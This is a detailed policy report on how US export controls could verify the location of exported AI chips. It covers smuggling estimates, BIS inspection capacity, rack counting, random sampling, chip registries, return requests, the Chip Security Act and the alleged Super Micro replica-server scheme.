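A lithography machine usually goes straight from its maker to a fab, but AI chips can change hands several times before they reach the final customer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the main routes. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some buy from server makers such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo, and the rest buy through distributors and resellers. The few major distributors rarely sell to the final customer. They supply many resellers around the world, most of them small firms.

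Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur buys eight servers containing 64 chips. Nvidia sells the chips to a server maker, which sells the servers to a distributor. The distributor sells them to a reseller in Singapore, which sells them to the company. An officer who wants to see the chips may have to get sales records from all of these firms. If the company sells two of the servers a year later, the officer also needs to find out who bought them.

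Nvidia and the server makers have limited reason to keep track of the chips they sell. Under US rules, they are not responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless they have "knowledge" that it plans to divert them, though BIS's guidance requires them to investigate warning signs. Foreign resellers are liable too, because US rules still apply to the chips. But Avellar and Grunewald warn that tracing chips through foreign companies may be impractical without help from those companies' governments.

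An officer also needs to know how many chips should be at a site. License applications and export filings list quantities and end users, but they track shipments over time and don't show what a data center holds today. BIS's general record-keeping rules don't require owners to keep inventory logs. Only data centers with a special form of validated end-user status must keep them, and those data centers must also report to BIS twice a year.

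### Estimates of smuggling

In the best-documented estimate, Epoch AI concludes that smugglers moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total AI computing power. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. In physical chips, the central estimate is about 169,000 for 2024 and 280,000 for 2025.

The institute reached this figure by combining two estimates. For the first, it counted the chips that prosecutors or journalists had reported missing or diverted, about 157,000 in total, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each might sell. The two methods gave similar central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents.

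Agreement between the methods is encouraging, but both depend on guesses. The largest is the share of smuggling that becomes public, which Epoch AI puts at about 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may have little in common with chip smuggling. Two cases also make up more than 80 percent of the chips on the list. In one, prosecutors say about $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers, containing perhaps 80,000 chips, went to a company that passed most of them on to China. The other involves 50,000 chips that Nvidia initially could not find at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that denies smuggling.

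A more recent estimate is higher. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. That would be around 750,000 chips at about 2 kilowatts each, the ratio implied by Heim's figure for the Abu Dhabi campus. Much of their data is private. Their public evidence is a gap in trade statistics. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China.

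Some of that gap has an innocent explanation. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that goes through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. The same trade category also includes ordinary servers. The paper argues that many are AI servers because those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers cost.

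A gap between two countries' records of the same trade is harder to explain. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records and company data to identify several other routes, including purchases by Chinese universities.

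This smuggling is large compared with legal trade. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026 under the new licensing policy. Even if China let BIS visit the buyer of every one of those chips, BIS would see far fewer chips than smugglers probably moved in 2025 alone.

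### How many checks can BIS make?

GAO reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made 1,033 end-use checks in 2013 and 1,509 in 2023, an increase of 46 percent. The number of enforcement positions grew by 44 percent from 2013 to 2024, so BIS seems to have made more checks mainly by hiring more people. The total fell to just over 1,440 in fiscal 2024, then rose to 1,840 in fiscal 2025. BIS doesn't explain the rise. Export control officers made most of these checks.

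BIS's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* lists 12 officers abroad, in Beijing, Hong Kong, Taipei, Singapore, New Delhi, Dubai, Istanbul, Frankfurt, Helsinki and Ottawa. If all 12 worked throughout fiscal 2025, they averaged about 135 checks each, or one every 1.6 working days. That leaves little time for long inspections, especially since the officers also train companies and work with local authorities. Of the five countries that the November 2026 rule singled out for diversion risk, only Singapore had an officer.

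Congress has given BIS more money, but less than the administration requested. The request for fiscal 2026 was $303 million, up from $191 million the year before. A House committee released a bill with the full amount (Export Compliance Daily, *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS*, 2025), but the final figure was $235 million (Torres, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, 2026). For fiscal 2027, BIS requested $450 million and a total of 1,077 positions (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*). It is unclear how much of this Congress will provide.

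Much of the money would not pay for visits. The 2026 request included 193 special agents in the United States but only 18 more officers abroad. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that those 18 would bring the total abroad to 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The 2027 request includes nearly $152 million for 290 more enforcement agents and 23 support specialists, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). BIS reports a "major ramp-up" in enforcement staff during 2026 but gives no numbers.

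Agents at home can still help, since they investigate smugglers and some travel abroad on Sentinel trips. BIS also had good reason to ask for them, because its field agents were handling an average of 23 cases each, compared with 6 to 10 for agents doing similar work at the FBI. But a larger budget does not directly increase the number of checks. If BIS had all 30 officers and each worked at the 2025 rate, it could make about 4,300 checks a year.

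BIS has not published an estimate of how many officers it would need to check AI chips. GAO found in June 2025 that BIS had last done a bureau-wide workforce plan in 2016 and that its workload figures do not include how long each activity takes.

### The arithmetic for one million chips

The table shows how long BIS would take to verify a million chips abroad if it used all 1,840 of its yearly checks on them, and if it used a tenth. A tenth is more realistic, because officers also have to check aircraft parts, machine tools and many other goods.

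| Each visit covers | Visits needed | Time at 1,840 visits a year | Time at 184 visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 chip | 1,000,000 | 543 years | 5,435 years |
| A server of 8 chips | 125,000 | 68 years | 679 years |
| A rack of 72 chips | 13,889 | 7.5 years | 75 years |
| A site with 1,000 chips | 1,000 | 6.5 months | 5.4 years |
| A site with 10,000 chips | 100 | 3 weeks | 6.5 months |

The 543-year figure assumes a separate visit for each chip, which nobody would choose. An officer who has traveled to a data center will check more than one chip while there. BIS would come close to one visit per chip only if a law counted every chip separately, as the 1997 law did with computers. If the chips are in large data centers, BIS can reach them all with a small part of its current capacity.

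After reaching a building, an officer still has to check the chips inside. At two minutes per serial number, one officer would need 333 hours, or about 42 working days, to read 10,000 of them. At the current pace, the same officer could complete about 26 ordinary checks in that time.

How long an inspection takes depends mainly on which labels the officer reads. The next table assumes two minutes per label, a site with 10,000 chips in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, and officers who work 220 eight-hour days a year. Each rack holds 18 trays of four chips.

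| What the officer reads | Labels per site | Hours per site | Officer-years for 100 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack labels | 139 | 5 | 0.3 |
| Tray labels | 2,500 | 83 | 5 |
| Chip serial numbers | 10,000 | 333 | 19 |

Reading the serial numbers on a million chips would therefore take 19 officers a full year, not counting travel or paperwork, and BIS had 12. Two minutes per chip may be too low an estimate, because the chips are inside the trays and an officer might have to ask staff to shut down equipment and pull it out. At ten minutes per chip, the job would take 95 officers a full year. An officer could save nearly all of this time by having the data center's software list the serial numbers, but would then be relying on a computer the data center controls.

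Paying for the inspections would not be the hardest part. The 226 enforcement positions in the 2026 request would have cost an average of about $470,000 each. At that rate, 19 officers would cost around $9 million a year, although posting them abroad might cost more. The government could recover this cost by charging a fee of about $9 per chip on a million chips worth $40,000 each.

Repeat visits raise the total more, since a check is valid only for the day it happens. If BIS visits a site once a year and a diversion is equally likely on any day, an officer's first chance to discover it will come six months later on average. Quarterly visits would cut this to about six weeks. For 100 sites, that means 400 visits a year, equal to more than a fifth of the checks BIS now makes. Reading every serial number each quarter would take 76 officers.

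BIS would also have to keep watching chips exported in earlier years. If companies export another million each year and each chip stays under control for five years, BIS will eventually have five million to watch. At 10,000 chips per site and four visits to each site a year, that would take 2,000 visits a year, more than BIS now makes for all goods. The number of sites may grow more slowly than the number of chips, though, because companies are building larger data centers. The planned Abu Dhabi campus could hold as many chips as 250 of the sites in this example.

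Small buyers are a much bigger problem. Suppose 90 large sites hold 900,000 of the million chips, and 1,000 small buyers hold 100 each. Visiting everyone once would take 1,090 visits, 1,000 of them to buyers who together hold a tenth of the chips. Quarterly visits would take about 4,400 trips a year, slightly more than even 30 officers could manage. BIS would have to leave out most of the small buyers or check only a sample.

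### Can an inspector simply count racks?

Some US officials have argued that AI chips are easy to inspect because they come in large units. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made this argument in May 2025 while defending planned chip sales to the UAE. In a statement that ChinaTalk reproduces, he said that AI supercomputers are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, so smuggling them is nothing like hiding diamonds in a briefcase. He said that "an auditor can just visit the data center and count server racks" to confirm that the chips are in place.

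Sacks repeated the point at an Amazon Web Services event the following month (Alper, 2025, *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*). He said there that the racks "don't walk out doors" and that it is "very easy" to verify where they are (PC Gamer, *Trump's AI czar echoes Jen-Hsun*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also argued that nobody would load racks weighing tons onto a forklift or truck, and that chip smuggling probably got too much attention (The National, 2025). In March 2026, Sacks again criticized people who had said that chips sold to the UAE would end up in China (Combs, 2026, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*).

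For large, permanent data centers, this argument is mostly right. A site with 10,000 chips in Nvidia's 72-chip racks has only 139 racks, and an officer could count them in less than an hour. Even the Abu Dhabi campus, with 2.5 million chips, would have about 35,000 racks. At ten seconds per rack, four officers could count them in three days. The chips in each rack are worth nearly $3 million, so the owner should know exactly how many chips it has. An officer could also compare the count with the site's electricity use.

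It also helps if the operator is a well-known company with a lot to lose. ChinaTalk cites a Bloomberg report that US companies would receive 80 percent of the chips going to the UAE. Those companies would probably notice if a rack disappeared, and they could lose access to new chips if they hid the loss. Under these conditions, a quick count every few months would make it hard to steal thousands of chips unnoticed.

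A rack count is much less useful against smaller thefts. Staff can pull out a tray with four chips, worth about $160,000, and leave the rack standing. If they did this to one tray in every rack at a site with 10,000 chips, they could remove 556 chips without changing the number of racks. An officer would have to check the trays and confirm that they were real. ChinaTalk's article raises this objection and describes remote access by Chinese customers, which no rack count would reveal, as a greater risk than physical smuggling.

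Some chips also leave a site for legitimate reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US computing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year. An officer who finds a few chips missing therefore needs repair records to tell theft from routine replacement. A dishonest owner could also claim that stolen chips had broken.

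The weight of the racks also offers less protection than Sacks and Kratsios suggested, because a smuggler can truck racks out of a data center the same way they came in. Servers are even easier to divert before they are installed. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say that the buyer couldn't use or store the huge number of servers it ordered, and that most of them went on to China through brokers. There was no working data center for an officer to monitor.

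A visit might still have exposed the scheme, since an honest count would have found far too few servers. A simple power calculation might also have exposed it, without a visit. Grunewald notes that the Bangkok company that reportedly received the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity to run them, while all of Thailand had only a few hundred. BIS could have asked the company where it planned to run the servers.

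The best public test of counting racks is Nvidia's check on Megaspeed, a company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, reportedly to rent them out from data centers in Southeast Asia. At the US government's request, Nvidia visited the sites and recorded servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips, which left about 50,000 unaccounted for. The count revealed this discrepancy without anyone reading every chip's serial number.

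It did not settle where the missing chips were. Nvidia later said it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many it had found there. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "counted every one". According to Grunewald, however, Nvidia gave US officials the names of eight operators whose data centers it had visited, and two denied housing any Megaspeed equipment. A year after the first count, the public evidence still doesn't show whether all the chips were in Southeast Asia or some had gone to China.

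Such a count is unreliable in warehouses because stored equipment is easy to move. Suppose a company should have 20,000 chips, half in each of two warehouses, but has sold 10,000. If Nvidia's staff visit one warehouse on Monday and the other on Friday, the company can truck the remaining servers from the first to the second between visits, and the count will still total 20,000. To prevent this, inspectors could visit both on the same day, put seals on the equipment, or record serial numbers and look for duplicates. All of these take more people or more time than counting racks.

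Counting racks also doesn't help BIS find buyers it doesn't know about. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 sellers of restricted chips in China in 2024, many of them with dozens of chips a month, according to Epoch AI. The New York Times found a seller whose customers ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time. An order of 240 chips is 30 servers, which would fit in a storeroom. By the time an officer reached the original buyer, the servers could be in another country, leaving the officer with no rack to count and perhaps no address for the next visit.

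## Can inspecting a random sample replace inspecting every chip?

Inspecting a few hundred randomly chosen AI chips can show whether a large share of all exported chips has gone missing. The number needed is almost the same for ten million chips as for one million. But the method requires a complete list of chips to draw from, which BIS doesn't have, and a small sample reveals little about any one owner.

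### How large must the sample be?

Suppose a share f of all chips is missing. If an inspector picks one chip at random, the chance that it is where it should be is 1 − f. The chance that n chips picked this way are all in place is (1 − f)^n, so the chance of finding at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 percent of chips are missing, a sample of 10 has about a 10 percent chance of including a missing one. The table shows how many chips an inspector needs to draw to raise that chance to 95 percent.

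| Share of chips missing | Missing chips, if there are 1 million in total | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 50,000 | 59 |
| 1 percent | 10,000 | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 1,000 | 2,995 |

The total number of chips doesn't appear in the formula, but it makes a small difference in practice because an inspector never needs to draw the same chip twice. With 1 percent missing, the exact sample size is 299 out of a million chips, 294 out of 10,000 and 258 out of 1,000. Sampling saves almost no work for owners with very few chips. If one chip is missing out of 100, the inspector has to check 95.

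The total matters more if the government cares about a number of chips rather than a share. A Chinese company that wants to train a leading model needs thousands of chips, however many exist elsewhere. Ten thousand chips are 1 percent of one million but only 0.1 percent of ten million, so the sample has to grow tenfold, to 2,995 chips, which is still a tiny part of ten million.

Random sampling would easily detect smuggling on its present scale if the smuggled chips were on the list. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 was 280,000 smuggled chips. If the world had 20 million AI chips, that would be 1.4 percent of them, and a random sample of 213 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. At Megaspeed, Nvidia's first count left about 50,000 of 136,000 chips unaccounted for. An inspector who asked to see seven randomly chosen chips there would have had a 96 percent chance of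 picking at least one of the 50,000.

A random sample would also let BIS estimate how much diversion there is, which its current checks can't do. If three chips out of 299 were missing, BIS could infer that the true share of missing chips was probably between 0.2 and 2.9 percent. If none were missing, it could be fairly confident that the share was below 1 percent. But out of a million chips, nearly 10,000 could still have been smuggled.

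### All owners together, or each one?

Sampling reduces travel less than it reduces the number of chips to inspect. In the earlier example of a million chips, 90 large sites hold 10,000 each and 1,000 small buyers hold 100 each. A random sample of 299 chips would be spread over about 85 of the large sites and 30 of the small buyers. Officers would need about 115 visits, instead of 1,090 to reach every site and buyer, but would inspect only a few chips on most of them.

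BIS would travel less if it picked three sites at random and read 100 serial numbers at each, but this would be a much weaker test than drawing chips at random from the whole list, because missing chips are likely to be concentrated in a few places. Suppose there are 100 equal sites and one has sold all its chips. Three randomly chosen sites have a 3 percent chance of including that site, while 299 chips drawn from the whole list have a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip.

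The work grows much faster if BIS wants to test each owner separately. Sampling 299 chips from each of 500 owners would mean checking about 149,500 chips, or exactly 138,500 if each owner has 2,000. At two minutes per serial number, reading 149,500 would occupy nearly three officers for a year, and they would also have to make at least 500 visits. BIS could instead aim to detect a 5 percent loss at each owner, which would take 59 chips per owner and 29,500 in total. But an owner of 2,000 chips could then sell several dozen with a good chance of passing.

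### What the formula assumes

These figures hold only if the list includes every chip, the selection is random, inspectors can reach any chip they draw, and the owner can't substitute another chip for it.

A random sample can include only chips on the list it is drawn from. If the list covers 900,000 chips out of a million and smugglers take chips only from the other 100,000, no sample will reveal the smuggling, however large it is. Smugglers would have a strong reason to buy unlisted chips.

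A computer can easily pick chips at random, but the owner must not learn too early which ones it picked. BIS now often notifies a company before a visit. If a company knew a few weeks ahead which serial numbers an officer wanted to see, it might be able to borrow back any of those chips it no longer had.

Access is likely to be the hardest condition to meet in China. Suppose officials there let BIS see 80 percent of the chips it draws. The other 20 percent could all be missing, and the sample wouldn't show it. BIS could count every refusal as a missing chip, which would remove the incentive to use refusals to hide missing chips. But then it couldn't distinguish a smuggler from an honest company whose government had blocked the visit.

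The more often owners can pass off fakes as missing chips, the larger the sample inspectors need. If the fakes work half the time, a 1 percent loss is as hard to detect as a 0.5 percent loss, and the sample has to double to 598. If they always work, no sample is large enough to reveal the loss.

### The missing list

A chip registry would record each controlled chip's serial number, owner and location. BIS's current records are a poor substitute, because they show only past shipments and most owners don't have to keep inventory logs. The records are also incomplete, because many exports need no license, and chips shipped directly from Taiwan to a third country may not appear in US export filings, since they never leave from the United States.

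Exporters of high-performance computers have had to report certain shipments to BIS since the late 1990s, which sets a precedent for collecting better data. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) proposed a similar duty for AI chips. Exporters would apply for a license, which BIS would normally approve, and in return would report the chips for a registry. Owners would then have to update the registry when they resold, lost or destroyed a chip.

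The first entry for each chip would be easy to create, since a few companies design nearly all the chips and could supply the serial numbers. Keeping the entries current would be harder. Avellar and Grunewald warn that covering reexports would take cooperation from foreign resellers and governments, which may not be available everywhere. A reseller in Singapore who plans to send chips to China is unlikely to report the sale accurately. But a false entry would still help, because it would name a supposed owner whom BIS could ask to produce the chip.

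Honest mistakes would also cause false alarms. If owners everywhere replaced 0.45 percent of their chips in a year, as the US computing center mentioned earlier did, and nobody updated the registry, a sample of 299 chips would have a 74 percent chance of including at least one discrepancy even if nobody had smuggled anything. BIS would then have to investigate each case or accept some missing chips as normal, which would make it easier for smuggling to go unnoticed.

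Chips already abroad are another problem. BIS could ask their owners to register them, but owners who had already sold their chips to China would have a strong reason not to. The registry would therefore start out least complete where the risk is highest, and that gap would shrink only as older chips wore out or became obsolete.

A registry would be useful even without random sampling. BIS could notice two companies claiming the same serial number, or a buyer with far more registered chips than its data center can power. An officer counting racks would also know how many to expect.

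### A program for export controls

CNAS designed its inspection program to detect the loss of 10,000 chips, about enough for a large AI cluster in 2023. It calculated the number of inspections as

ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

Here p is the required confidence, N is the number of missing chips to detect, and S is the total stock. This is the earlier formula rearranged, with N/S as the missing share. If 10,000 chips are missing from a stock of one million, 90 percent confidence requires about 229 inspections. To reach that confidence every six months, BIS would need about 460 inspections a year, which CNAS rounded to 500, or one chip in 2,000. With ten million chips, it would need about 5,000 a year.

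CNAS suggested starting with a pilot costing under $1 million, using some of BIS's existing end-use checks. The full program would have three central staff and one person at each of 30 US commercial offices abroad, and could handle up to 30,000 chips a year. CNAS estimated the full program's annual costs as follows.

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 33 staff at about $300,000 each | $9.9 million |
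| 100 spare chips to lend to owners, replaced every five years | $0.8 million |
| Cameras and scanners | $0.12 million |
| 5,000 inspections at $200 each | $1 million |
| Total | $11.8 million |

Nearly all of this is fixed cost, so extra inspections are cheap. Raising the number from 500 to 5,000 adds $0.9 million. Using the full capacity of 30,000 inspections would cost about $17 million at the same rates. The total for 5,000 inspections is about 5 percent of BIS's fiscal 2026 budget, which seems reasonable for a program that could detect smuggling on the scale Epoch AI describes. But the estimate includes little for running the registry or investigating missing chips, and both could cost much more than the inspections.

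The program would work best against large smugglers. If prosecutors are right about the Super Micro case, one buyer received perhaps 80,000 chips and passed most of them on. At a sampling rate of one chip in 2,000, BIS would have asked this buyer for about 40 chips in a year. Someone who smuggles 240 chips has only an 11 percent chance of being asked for one within a year.

BIS could improve those odds by sampling risky owners more heavily, as CNAS recommends. If it drew one chip in 100 from small or unfamiliar buyers, the same smuggler would have a 91 percent chance of receiving a request. If such buyers held 100,000 chips, this would take 1,000 inspections a year. CNAS also suggests exempting purchases of eight or fewer chips. This would spare many harmless customers, but a smuggler could avoid inspection by buying 240 chips in 30 orders of eight through different companies.

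### A scheme for checking how chips are used

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, used sampling for a more ambitious purpose. The scheme is meant to verify rules on training large AI models, including future agreements between countries, and would also look at what the chips had been doing. ("Chinchilla" is the name of a language model.)

In this scheme, each chip saves a record of part of its memory at random times. If the chip is training a model, the record captures a piece of that model. Inspectors draw chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for tampering and collect the records. The owner must then show which training run produced each record. To hide a forbidden run, the owner would have to keep inspectors from seeing a record from any of the chips involved.

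The sample size calculation is the same as before, except that f is now the share of chips that took part in the run, multiplied by the chance that such a chip has saved a record since the last round of inspections. If a chip saves a record every ten days on average and inspections take place every 30 days, that chance is about 95 percent.

The share of chips that hold evidence of a particular training run can be very small. Shavit considers a training run of 10^25 operations and ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. About 105 of these chips could complete the run in a year, so only about one chip in 100,000 would hold any evidence of it. For a 90 percent chance of detecting the run within a month of its end, inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector could handle 1,000 chips a year, so the work would take about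 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

That is almost 50 times as many inspections as CNAS would need for the same number of chips, because CNAS would be looking for 10,000 missing chips instead of 105 misused ones. Larger training runs are much easier to find. For a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 operations hidden among ten million H100s, Shavit's figure falls to about 6,000 inspections a year.

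Several owners could also each contribute a few chips to a forbidden run, so that none of them stands out. Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as a single pool and sampling from it. This avoids testing each owner separately, but it requires a worldwide registry and the cooperation of every government with a large number of chips.

The scheme addresses violations that no location check can detect, since a chip can train a forbidden model without leaving its rack. But it depends on chips that keep these records and on reliable ways to match a record to a training run, which Shavit presents as open technical problems. Many chips already in use may lack the necessary security features. CNAS's program needs only a list and a way to recognize a genuine chip, so BIS could start it much sooner.

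### Asking owners to send in their chips

Both proposals allow owners to bring chips to the inspectors. For export controls, BIS would do this through a random return request, drawing a serial number from the registry and telling the owner to send that chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a deadline of 24 to 48 hours and a well-known carrier such as FedEx or DHL. Staff there compare the chip's identifiers with the registry, inspect the chip for signs of tampering and send it back. If the chip arrives late or not at all, BIS investigates or sends an officer.

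This could largely solve the travel problem posed by small buyers. In the earlier example, quarterly visits to 1,000 small buyers would take 4,000 trips a year. BIS could instead ask each buyer for one randomly chosen chip every quarter. At CNAS's rate of $200 per inspection, this would cost about $800,000 a year, plus the fixed costs. A buyer who had sold every chip would fail the first request. The chance of failing at least once within a year would be 94 percent for a buyer who had sold half their chips, but only 19 percent for one who had sold five out of 100.

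The burden on large data centers would probably be small, since their staff already replace faulty chips. CNAS estimated that these replacements were 10 to 100 times as common as its inspections would be. The more recent figure of 0.45 percent a year gives a ratio of about nine to one, slightly below that range but still manageable. BIS could also lend the owner a spare chip.

CNAS's $50 shipping estimate may be too low for newer hardware. The estimate is for a single chip, but the owner of a 72-chip rack might have to send a whole tray, worth about $160,000. Owners would want insurance and might have to interrupt work on the rest of the rack. The US posts would need secure storage and staff who can recognize a genuine chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest limiting these costs by starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

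The short deadline is supposed to prevent a smuggler from bringing a chip back from China in time, but a courier could carry the chip on a four-hour flight from Hong Kong to Singapore and then send it to the embassy by FedEx. At one request per 2,000 chips, a company that had smuggled 10,000 would receive only about five requests a year, so it could easily afford the flights.

An owner that had diverted its chips would still need to get the requested chip back from whoever was using it. A company that had moved chips to its own data center in China could probably do this, but a broker who had sold them to strangers usually couldn't. Return requests should therefore work better against brokers than against a well-organized company with government support. More frequent requests and shorter deadlines would make cheating harder for both, but would also increase the burden on honest owners.

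Owners might also send a replica, or a different chip with a copied serial number. Even a genuine chip that arrives on time shows only that the owner could get it quickly, not which building it came from or who had been using it remotely.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as high, meaning they think it is hard for even state-backed smugglers to evade. They base this rating on their own judgment, not on tests. It seems too generous for state-backed smugglers, who could easily fly in a few chips.

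### From proposal to law

There is no public sign that BIS has created a chip registry or tried random return requests. Nearly three years after the CNAS proposal, Avellar and Grunewald still class return requests as "novel", meaning that nobody uses them for export controls. (Grunewald also co-wrote the 2023 proposal.)

The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and in June its supporters proposed adding a version to the annual defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. This could be a periodic on-site audit or inventory, a statement from a trusted company that it still has all its chips, or a system that checks a chip's location remotely. Commerce could also accept other methods that give it "significant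 confidence", which might include return requests.

The bill would allow a registry but not require one. Commerce "may" keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and may require companies to supply this information. The power to require information covers people involved with chips "being exported" or transferred, so it is unclear whether Commerce could use it to register chips that are already abroad and staying where they are.

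Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticizes both the optional record and the word "periodic", because owners can prepare for inspections that are neither random nor at short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the sampling formula supports the point. Commerce could still choose chips at random under this wording, so a lot would depend on the rules it writes.

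In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The association's objection is much weaker against a registry with return requests, which needs no new technology in the chips.

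The negotiated defense bill, released on December 8, includes the Chip Security Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee on December 9 and then to both chambers for a final vote. If the final version keeps the June wording and becomes law in December 2026, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement, and could do so without creating a registry.

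## Can inspectors be shown fake hardware?

Counting racks and drawing samples work only if the inspector is looking at real chips. US prosecutors say that in 2025, smugglers filled warehouses in Southeast Asia with replicas of servers that they had already sent to China. The replicas were allegedly meant to deceive the manufacturer's auditors and, later, a Commerce Department official conducting a post-shipment verification. The evidence in the case, *United States v. Liaw*, has not yet been tested at trial.

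### The alleged scheme

On March 19, 2026, a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people linked to the California server maker Super Micro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the scheme worked like this:

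1. Liaw and Chang had executives at a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", order servers as if for its own use.
2. Super Micro shipped the servers, many of them assembled in the United States, to its facilities in Taiwan and then on to Company-1.
3. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China without a license.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers this way in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

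As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to have the holds lifted, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data center space for everything it was buying. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* reports prosecutors' claim that during one inspection, a company auditor who should have been on site was enjoying himself elsewhere at Company-1's expense.

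The defendants allegedly staged thousands of "dummy" servers, physical replicas that didn't work, for these audits. The Justice Department has published photographs of some that it says were set out for an audit in August 2025.

Some of the same replicas allegedly reappeared that December, before the Commerce Department's verification. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker unpacked them and used a hair dryer to transfer labels and serial-number stickers to the replicas and their boxes. The two then allegedly repacked the replicas in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them at work.

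### What prosecutors have proved

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. The four counts covered violating export controls, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstructing justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The March charges did not include obstruction. A judge will sentence Sun in September 2027, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The plea establishes Sun's guilt, but it doesn't prove every detail of the indictment or anyone else's guilt.

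Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). The trial has reportedly moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders knew nothing of the scheme.

On December 8, prosecutors announced charges against a fourth person, Chinese executive Shuwei "Sam" Shao. They now allege that the conspirators diverted servers partly for Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao and Chang are at large, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

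The photographs and footage make it likely that the replicas existed and that someone prepared them for inspectors. It is for a court to decide who ordered them and who at Super Micro knew about them.

### What could the December visit establish?

If the officer did an ordinary check, he or she compared serial numbers in the warehouse with the shipping papers. A match would have shown that the right labels were there, but not that the boxes held working servers or that the servers held Nvidia chips.

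Even real servers would not have shown the officer how the buyer would use them, because they were still in boxes. Leaving servers in boxes is also expensive. If they lose their value evenly over five years, a stock worth $510 million loses about $60 million in the seven months from May to December. An honest buyer might accept that loss for a while if its data center was late, but the officer would have good reason to ask when and where the servers would be installed.

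There appears to be no public record of how BIS rated the check or whether the officer believed the replicas were real. Prosecutors wrote only that the replicas were part of "an attempt to pass" the inspection. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a senior official says the purpose was to "mislead inspectors", which also doesn't show whether the replicas worked. Some press accounts suggest they did. *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026) describes the replicas as used to "fool" the Commerce Department, but the release it reports on does not state that they succeeded.

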